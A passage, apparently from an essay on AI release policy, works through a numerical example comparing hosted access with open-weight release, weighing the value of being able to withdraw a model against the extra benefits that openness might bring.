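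Reversibility is more useful for choosing between two kinds of release. Suppose hosted access and open weights would each save 50 million hours and cause 200 losses a year, but there is a 10% chance that a new method of attack will raise the losses to 600 from the second year. At every permissible rate, withdrawing the system would then be better than keeping it available, but only hosted access would make withdrawal possible. For that second year, the ability to withdraw has an expected value of 1 million hours at the lowest rate and 25 million at the highest.

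If the open release has no other advantages, hosted access is better. If openness would save users an extra 10 million hours in the second year, for example by letting them adapt the model to more languages, the two releases are unranked for that year. Hosting also has a disadvantage, because it lets a developer withdraw R+ and go through the sequence that ends with R. A developer that publishes the weights of R+ can't take the improvement away from people who have already downloaded it.
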